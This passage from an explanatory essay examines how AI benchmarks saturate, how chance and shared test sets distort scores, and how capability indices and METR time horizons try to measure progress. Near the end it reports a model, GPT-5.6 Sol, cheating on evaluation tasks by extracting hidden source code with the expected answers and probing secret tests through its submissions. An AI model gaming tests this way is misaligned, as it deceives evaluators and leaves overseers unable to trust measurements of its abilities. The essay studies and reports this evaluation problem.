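of the old time. The team can then make 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3, times as many releases. The 36% is chosen to fit and the real cause may be different, for example that people used AI for code that they would otherwise not have bothered to write. But the calculation shows that the two findings are compatible. It also shows why a benchmark of code-writing could be entirely accurate and still give a poor forecast of how much software people will finish.

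As Margondai and colleagues note, claims that models do GDPval tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply than professionals include only the cost of running the model. Someone still has to specify the task, check the result and fit it into the rest of the work.

The programming study measured the effect of using AI, not of using a higher-scoring model, so it can't show how much an extra ten points on a benchmark would help. To find that out, researchers would have to give models with different scores to similar teams and compare what the teams finish.

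## Why does a benchmark stop being useful?

In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The best scores then levelled off, according to the newsletter article *BYOB*, although the same models were making double-digit gains on other benchmarks. MMLU was saturated, with top scores too close together to show that the models were still improving.

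### Bunching, noise and faults

Scores bunch together because a test has a maximum. On a 500-question test, a system can answer up to 250 more questions correctly than a rival that gets 250 right, but at most 25 more than one that gets 475 right.

Chance then hides the differences that remain. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 95% score on 500 questions is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500), or about one percentage point. Chance affects both scores in a comparison, so the standard error of the gap between two such scores is about 1.4 points. A lead has to be nearly three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only five points are left on the scale. Chance has a larger effect in the middle of the scale (the standard error of a single score is 2.2 points at 50%), but rival systems there can easily be ten or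 twenty points apart. Telling 95% from 96% with the same confidence takes about 3,400 questions, or somewhat fewer if both systems tend to miss the same questions.

As scores rise, faults in the test also account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 15 of the 500 questions. Those 15 are a small part of the errors of a system that fails 200 questions, but they could be most of the errors of one that fails 25. Once a system answers all the other questions correctly, it can raise its score only by giving the wrong answers listed in the key. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found much the same problem at a score of about 80%.

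Hiring better question writers helps only up to a point. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, the research engineer Florian Brand says that test makers recruited undergraduates, then PhD students, then leading specialists, and that even the specialists are sometimes slightly wrong. Models now catch some of the specialists' mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of its problems.

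### How common is saturation?

Mubashara Akhtar and colleagues tried to answer this question in a 2026 study of 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. They started with 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks in total. From these, they kept only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, had clear scoring rules and had a reasonably current leaderboard. They added others from highly cited papers and from searches for missing kinds, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 then recorded properties of each benchmark, and the analysis used 14 that relate to saturation, including age, number of questions, language, answer format and who wrote the questions.

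Their saturation index compares the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in those scores. The figures they give for individual benchmarks fit the formulas

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if all five scores are the same and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores ran from 98.2% to 99.2%. The spread is 1.0 points and the standard error is 3.4, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields, has an index of only 0.22, with its top five scores spread over 11.4 points.

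A standard error of 3.4 points is surprisingly large, since the usual formula gives about 0.7 for a difference between scores this high on 500 questions. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately reduced the influence of test size, and their figures match a calculation that divides by the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. With the usual standard error, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, far below the cut-off. Some extra allowance is sensible, because luck alone would typically spread five equally able systems over about 1.6 standard errors. But the number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends heavily on the choice of standard error, and their order from most to least saturated is more trustworthy than that number.

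By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them to a very high degree. LiveBench is an odd case. Its index was 0.99 even though its best systems scored only about 79%, so a saturated test is not always one that systems have mastered. LiveBench also gets regular new questions to prevent contamination, but its top scores were still close together.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Taken alone, this trend could be due to chance. When the researchers considered all the properties together, age and number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Citation counts made no clear difference after the researchers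 allowed for age.

Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give two examples that had stayed unsaturated for a long time: ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models scored below the average person. Systems have since come close to solving the second version of ARC-AGI, and *BYOB* reports near-perfect scores on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Expert work therefore seems to delay saturation but not prevent it.

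Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit. Privacy still helps against contamination, but it can't and shouldn't stop systems from getting better at that kind of question.

### Are benchmarks wearing out faster?

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), El Filali and Bedar write that early benchmarks such as MNIST and ImageNet drove progress for years, whereas benchmarks now go from impossible to saturated in months. The table gives four examples. The first two come from Akhtar and colleagues, the third from OpenAI's audit, and the last from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

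| Benchmark | Best score at or near launch | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.9%, March 2021 (on the larger set it belongs to) | 99.2%, 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8%, November 2023 | 87.7%, 2025 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

The launch score for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of that benchmark, was on 50 problems, and GPT-6 Astra's later score was on a corrected set of 43. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would have been about 9% on the rest. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

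A designer partly chooses how long a benchmark will last, so a short lifespan doesn't necessarily mean that progress is getting faster. El Filali and Bedar recommend launching a benchmark when the best models score between 0.1% and 10%, and consider one that starts at 80% no longer useful. According to Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), models saturated GLUE, a 2018 benchmark of language understanding, within a year, and its replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster. Scores rose slightly more slowly on the harder benchmarks that followed.

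A low starting score doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will stay useful for long, as FrontierMath Tier 4 shows. It also matters how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A pupil who spends a week learning three-digit multiplication can go from almost no marks to nearly full marks on an exam that tests only that, but will barely improve their score on an exam that ranges from counting to calculus.

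A popular chart of benchmark lifetimes has a related weakness. To put different tests on one graph, Contextual AI calculates

(score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

so that every benchmark begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches people. Suppose people score 90% on two tests. On one the first systems score 40%, and on the other 80%. A gain of five points covers a tenth of the distance on the first test and half of it on the second, so the second line is five times as steep. Contextual AI notes that scientists and journalists have used an earlier version of the chart as a quick way to show that progress is accelerating. The steepness also depends on how good the first systems happened to be and on the human baseline.

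Benchmarks would also stop being useful sooner if more effort went into raising scores on them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says that raising a score is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create a meaningful test. Companies also have good reason to spend the money, because their chief executives now quote MMLU scores to shareholders, as Hardt observes.

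Faster progress is probably part of the explanation, because systems have improved on many different kinds of test, including some new ones. But a benchmark's lifetime also depends on the designer's choices and the developers' priorities, so it is a poor measure of any one of these factors. Writing new questions of the same kind is a more direct way to check whether developers have targeted a benchmark. If they have only fitted their systems to the old questions, scores should be lower on the new ones, and the most recent systems should show the largest drops.

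### What happens when everyone uses the same test

Researchers can fit a system to a test without training it on the questions. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 versions of a system, all of which would get 90% right in the long run, and tries them on the same 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.3 points, and the highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the average, so the best version scores around 93.4%. The laboratory publishes that version, but it gets 90% on new questions, like all the others, because it was selected for a score that was higher only because the version happened to suit those 500 questions.

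This example slightly overstates the effect of luck, because versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores vary less by chance. The size of the test matters more. With 50,000 questions, the luckiest version would score only about 90.3%.

When a whole field shares one test, its researchers do this selection together. They publish what worked and others build on it, so each paper inherits choices that were made using the same test questions. Statisticians recommended keeping test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put it on the internet. Hardt says more than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

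Goodhart's law covers deliberate fitting as well as this accidental selection. *Benchmarking Culture*, a machine-learning researcher's summary of a conference talk, makes the general point that "once you declare your expectations and metrics, everything becomes optimization". For example, a developer who knows that a benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions can train a model on multiple-choice questions, and its score will rise more than its knowledge does. Akhtar and colleagues cite work in which models learned to pick the right option on some tests without reading the question.

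On this reasoning, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 should have become worthless long ago.

### Hardt's defence: trust the order, not the score

Hardt, whose book on benchmarks came out in print in October 2026, accepts most of the criticisms but still thinks the old benchmarks worked, in that they reliably ranked models. Scores often don't carry over to new data, even similar data, but the order of the models usually does. If he is right, researchers could use ImageNet to find out which of two methods was better, even though its percentages meant little elsewhere.

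In the most careful test of this claim, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. The team then ran models from about a decade of research on the old and new images.

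Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
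| Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

On a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's first five guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%. Recht and colleagues point out that this wiped out about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts their new scores well:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2 points

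A model that was ten points ahead on the old images was about 11 points ahead on the new ones. The latest models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. They should have lost the most if researchers had mainly been fitting models to the old images, because they came after the most rounds of selection. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for at most a point or so of the drop. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed most of the drop to the new images being a little harder for the models. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the scores returned almost exactly to their old levels.

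The argument isn't conclusive, because models approaching 100% on the easier test have less room to improve there than on the harder one. This would make later models seem to lose less even if they had been somewhat fitted to the old images. The problem matters more for CIFAR-10, where the best model scored 98.4% and the line has a slope of 1.69. Still, this effect could not easily hide a large amount of fitting.

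Another team later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how the new images were selected. When the team corrected for this with new data, the gap shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6. It is less clear whether the new images were harder for people. Shankar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found that people did equally well on both sets, while all the models did worse on the new one. They also found that about 20% of ImageNet images have more than one valid label, so the usual scoring method counts some reasonable answers as wrong. Correcting for this changed the scores, but the corrected scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones, which fits Hardt's view that an imperfect test can still rank models correctly.

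Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) ran a more extreme test in *ImageNot*. They used noisy material from the web to build a data set as large as ImageNet but as different as possible in other respects. The main types of network from the ImageNet years ranked in the same order on both sets, and the improvements from one type to the next were strongly correlated across the two sets.

Other researchers got a less encouraging result when they tested networks on six sets of images collected for practical purposes, such as recognising leaf diseases, skin cancer or animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On four of the six, networks that had beaten VGG on ImageNet did little or no better than VGG. ImageNet rankings therefore carried over well to other large collections of web images, but less reliably to specialised work.

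The defence is also weakest among the leading models. PNASNet ranked first on the old images and third on the new ones, where it tied with NASNet-A at 72.2%. Its original lead over NASNet-A was only 0.4 points, too small to firmly establish an order that a replication could preserve. A saturated benchmark can still show that this year's models are better than those of five years ago, but not which of this year's models is best.

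### What language models changed

Hardt thinks language models have undermined even the rankings. Competitors on ImageNet mostly learned from the same training images, but each language model learns from its own huge collection of web text, and outsiders don't know what is in it. A worse model may come out ahead because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt compares this with ranking two students when one has crammed. He proposes training every model on the same examples of the task just before the test. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would measure what a model can learn to do rather than what it can do as sold.

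Language models can also attempt almost any task, so leaderboards combine many tests into one ranking. Hardt treats this as a voting problem, with the tests as voters, and such problems have no perfect solution. Suppose a leaderboard gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each test. Model A beats model B on two tests and loses on the third, so it leads by two points to one. Then two weak models join. They lose to both A and B on the first two tests, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A now has six points, three from each of the first two tests and none from the third. B has seven, two from each of the first two tests and three from the third. B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt says that adding weak models can reorder the top of popular leaderboards in the same way, and that the more varied the tests are, the more sensitive the ranking is to such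 irrelevant changes.

His third worry is that people may no longer be able to mark the answers. *BYOB* describes First Proof, a set of ten problems that 11 mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. No model could have seen the problems before, but in some of the fields only a few dozen people may be able to judge a solution. Using models as judges would be cheaper, but they favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this bias with a sample of human judgements, but when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, Hardt says even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

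### Each replacement starts a new series

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the old design for reasoning tests no longer works. Such tests used only text, were easy to mark, took people a few hours, and asked questions that human experts could answer better than machines. Epoch suggests dropping at least one of these features. For example, its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA flat-pack, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people can do in well under half an hour.

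There seems to be no shortage of new tests, but their scores can't be read as a continuation of the old ones. MMLU's replacement, MMLU-Pro, has ten possible answers per question instead of four, so the score for pure guessing falls from 25% to 10%. It also adds questions that need more reasoning. BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaced BIG-Bench Hard in 2025, and the best general-purpose model initially scored 23.9%. Plotting the two benchmarks as a single line would show a collapse in ability that never happened. Some replacements may not produce a percentage. In Epoch's collection of unsolved mathematical problems, for example, each problem is a separate case study.

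Linking scores on an old benchmark to scores on a new one requires systems that have been tested on both. Such systems become harder to find once laboratories stop using the old benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

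## Can results from different years be put on one scale?

Putting an old benchmark and a newer one on the same scale requires a common unit and systems that have been tested on both. Percentage points don't work as that unit, because one point can represent different amounts of progress at different score levels, even on the same test.

### Points, odds and steps

Suppose one system's score rises from 50% to 55% and another's from 90% to 95%. Both gain five points, but the first now makes a tenth fewer mistakes and the second makes half as many as before. A common alternative to the percentage is

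log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the share of right answers and ln is the natural logarithm. In log-odds the first gain is 0.20 and the second is 0.75, nearly four times as large.

Which unit is better depends on what people do with the answers. If each answer stands alone and someone corrects the wrong ones, both improvements avoid five corrections per 100 answers, so percentage points are fine. They are misleading if one wrong answer ruins a longer piece of work. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the system must get every step right, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of completing the task is its reliability per step raised to the 50th power.

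| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

A rise in per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds nine points on a test of single steps and about 60 points on a test of whole tasks. If reliability rose steadily over several years, scores on single steps would climb slowly, while scores on whole tasks would barely change and then jump. The contrast is less extreme in real systems because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

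Large language models could do some tasks, such as adding numbers with several digits, on which smaller models had scored close to zero. Some researchers called these abilities *emergent*, meaning that they appeared suddenly once models reached a certain size. In 2023, critics replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule, which gave a mark for a sum only if every digit was right. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose gradually with size.

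The critics were right that a score can jump suddenly without a sudden change in the model. But the jump can still matter. For example, an accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit. Partial credit is most useful as an early warning, and it only works as one if people know in advance which partial measure to watch.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A *capability index* is one number per model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

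predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, scores 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise with ability, and is low for a benchmark whose questions range from very easy to very hard. The formula resembles the one for Elo ratings, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The log-odds of the predicted score are a(C − D), so the formula in effect measures ability in log-odds.

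The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose, for example, that both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, which is 0. Model B scores 88%, or 2 in log-odds, so its ability is 2. On the new test B scores 27%, or −1 in log-odds, so that test's difficulty is one unit above B's ability, at 3. Model C scores 73% on the new test, or +1, so its ability is 4. From these values we can estimate that C would score about 98% on the old test and A about 5% on the new one.

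The answer depends on the slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and model C's ability only 3, so the improvement from B to C would be half as large. Two models tested on both benchmarks would be enough to determine the slope, but one is not. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer then adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

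The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in reading sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts the original GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch's published index uses different numbers for the same kind of scale. Like Elo ratings, Ho and colleagues' scale is meant as an interval scale, on which the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was about five times as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

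The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The estimate barely changed when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random. They also looked for signs that developers had targeted particular tests. Models did only 0.12 units better on benchmarks for which leading companies had published scores than on ones those companies had ignored, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is a rough check, since a company can train for a test without publishing its score, but it suggests that targeting accounts for a few months of apparent progress at most.

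The unit itself has less support. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which equal gains in ability add equal percentage points until a score hits 0 or 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the curve. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether going from 90% to 95% takes a larger gain in ability than going from 50% to 55%, which was the original problem. The index is also affected by faults in the tests and by how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its questions would count double.

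### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the leading models' scores, using a computer to find where the lines met. They met in April 2024. Progress was 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. This was 1.95 times as fast, just under the doubling the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

When tested on simulated data in which progress never changed pace, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had happened by only 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6. The bend in April 2024 is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration on its own.

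However, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a plausible cause of the bend. Every model that set a new record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The bend comes a few months too early to fit this explanation exactly, but the method can't date a bend precisely.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the unit. If log-odds are not the right measure of ability, 0.69 units may not be twice as much progress as 0.35.

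### Does AI ability have one dimension?

The index places models on a single scale, so a model that is better at coding should also be better at everything else. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted and some of Google's Gemini models did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, the pattern was reversed. They cite an analysis of almost the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

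A single scale reduces each model's results to one number, so it matters how much that number leaves out. Psychologists have studied this question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to language models. It looked for the weighted sum of a model's scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, which psychologists call the first factor. This factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 language models with scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% typically in people.

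Much of this could be because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore estimated how each benchmark's scores rose with release date and kept only how far each model was above or below that trend. The first factor still explained 77%. Models that are unusually good at mathematics for their release date tend to be unusually good at science questions and coding too.

Krakauer then argues that this general factor has been weakening as developers specialise. The table gives the factor's share on a set of four benchmarks.

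| Models released | Number of models | Share explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is almost worthless as evidence of specialisation, because with four models and four tests, even random numbers would typically give a first factor of around 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test. In all seven analyses where he could run one, the first factor was significant and a second was not. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, may be real, but it rests on only 15 models. Saturation would also produce a fall, because scores near the ceiling differ mostly by chance.

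His evidence that abilities trade off against one another has a similar problem. After removing the general factor, he found that the remaining differences were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. Some negative correlation is inevitable, because if we subtract each model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero. A model above its own average on one test must therefore be below it on at least one other. With five equally weighted tests, this arithmetic alone gives an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding.

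One number is therefore a good summary of how models differ on the usual benchmarks. Zhu found much the same for tests that imitate paid work. There may still be many separate abilities rather than one, which developers improve together by using more data and computing power. If those abilities began to improve at different rates, the index would depend more and more on which benchmarks Epoch included.

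### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR instead measures how hard a task is by how long it takes skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years' relevant experience on average and work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

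A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which one can rewrite as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. The gap can be larger. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one.

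This is the same curve as in the capability index, with the logarithm of the horizon as ability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. But difficulty here is based on how long people take, rather than on other models' scores as in the index. Readers can also understand an hour of a programmer's work without knowing benchmarks such as WinoGrande.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a system can work on its own. Systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task. The human times are also for someone new to the project, and a programmer who knew the code well would be quicker.

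The 50-step example shows how horizons can grow quickly without a sudden leap in reliability. A system that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps in a row. Cutting its error rate to a tenth, so that it gets 99.9% right, raises that to 693 steps, about ten times as many. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which METR's data fit a model of this kind, where every extra stretch of work carries the same risk of failure.

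A task's length only partly determines how hard it is for a machine. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. If length alone determined difficulty, it would have had some chance of success at each one.

### How fast is the horizon growing?

The answer depends heavily on the year in which the series starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) compares the original 170 tasks with a new set of 228. The last column gives the doubling times as yearly growth.

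| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The 2019 figure for the new tasks isn't fully independent of the old one, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Someone could cite this table to claim either that horizons roughly quadruple every year or that they grow seventeenfold. A long series averages out more noise because it contains more models, but it is a poor guide to the current pace if the pace has changed. A short series can pick up such a change, but a few unusual models can affect it greatly. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no range for the figure since 2024.

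Changing the tasks also changed the trend. With the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models were the same as before. METR thinks that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the new set is better overall.

The human times for long tasks are another reason for caution, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If the estimates were too long, they would inflate only the newest models' horizons, since earlier models failed these tasks anyway, and progress would seem to speed up. Measured horizons doubled about every 89 days between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, or about eight times in all. If the error had doubled the newest models' horizons, one of those doublings would be false, and the true doubling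 time would be about 101 days. An error that halves or doubles a single model's horizon therefore changes the trend much less.

METR's (2026) main defence, in a January note on the method's limitations, is that its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so it hardly matters for the long-run trend whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. The same reasoning answers part of Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If typical programmers took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But statements such as "this model can do a day's work" would still be wrong by a factor of two.

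Growth rates also seem to vary less between kinds of task than the horizons themselves. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and software tasks, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. On tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models see poorly. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon should therefore be reported with the kind of task it was measured on.

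### When models outgrow the tasks

A model's horizon is easiest to measure when the model succeeds at many tasks shorter than the horizon and fails many longer ones. The best models now fail too few of METR's tasks to be measured easily. No task in the set takes people more than 30 hours, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five take 16 hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

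Critics had pointed to thin data earlier. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original set had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but never on those of two to four hours, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Adding or removing a few tasks could have changed that figure considerably.

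For stronger models, the shape of the curve also affects the estimated horizon. In one check, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. The model's failures on a few easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right. There were too few long tasks to do much to correct this. A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect on all the curves. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the doubling times in the January table are probably a little too short.

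Other reasonable choices also change the results. Leaving out public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Allowing for errors in the human times might lower the horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this. Most of these values are within the model's confidence interval, which METR calculates by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from its set and refitting the curve.

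Cheating makes a far bigger difference. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. The model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task, and on another it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

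| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest values differ by a factor of 24, or about four and a half doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that is 13 months of progress. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

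None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task deserves no credit for it, but might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make the model look less able than it is. Counting it as success gives credit for behavior nobody wanted. Discarding the attempts left METR with no results on several of its most informative long tasks. Models might also have cheated less if the instructions had forbidden particular shortcuts, in which case the result would depend partly on how METR worded the tasks.

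METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible use of the available evidence, but METR was using the trend to interpret a measurement that was meant to extend the trend. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

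### What each scale keeps and what it assumes

| Scale | What one can compare | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage score | Results on the same questions under the same conditions | Equal numbers of points matter equally |
| Log-odds | Changes in the ratio of right to wrong answers | This ratio reflects ability, and the answer key is reliable near the ceiling |
| Capability index | Models that took different tests, if enough others link the tests | One number captures most of the differences, and the assumed curve is right |
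| Time horizon | Models and people, on one kind of task | Human time is a fair guide to difficulty for machines, and there are enough long tasks |

The capability index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Each additional unit on the index corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long, so steady progress of 0.55 units a year multiplies horizons by about 7.6 each year. Plotted over time, this progress is a straight line on the index but an ever steeper curve in hours. For example, a horizon that goes from one hour to two and then to four doubles each time, but it gains one hour in the first step and two in the second. Whether AI progress is accelerating can therefore depend on whether it is measured in hours or doublings.

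The agreement between the two methods makes it unlikely that the long rise comes from a quirk in either one. It is weaker evidence against errors they share, since they cover many of the same models and both rely mostly on well-defined tasks that software can mark. Developers can train models by trial and error on any task of this kind, so models may improve faster at such tasks than at work that is harder to judge. METR found that the systems it tested did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic marking.

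## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

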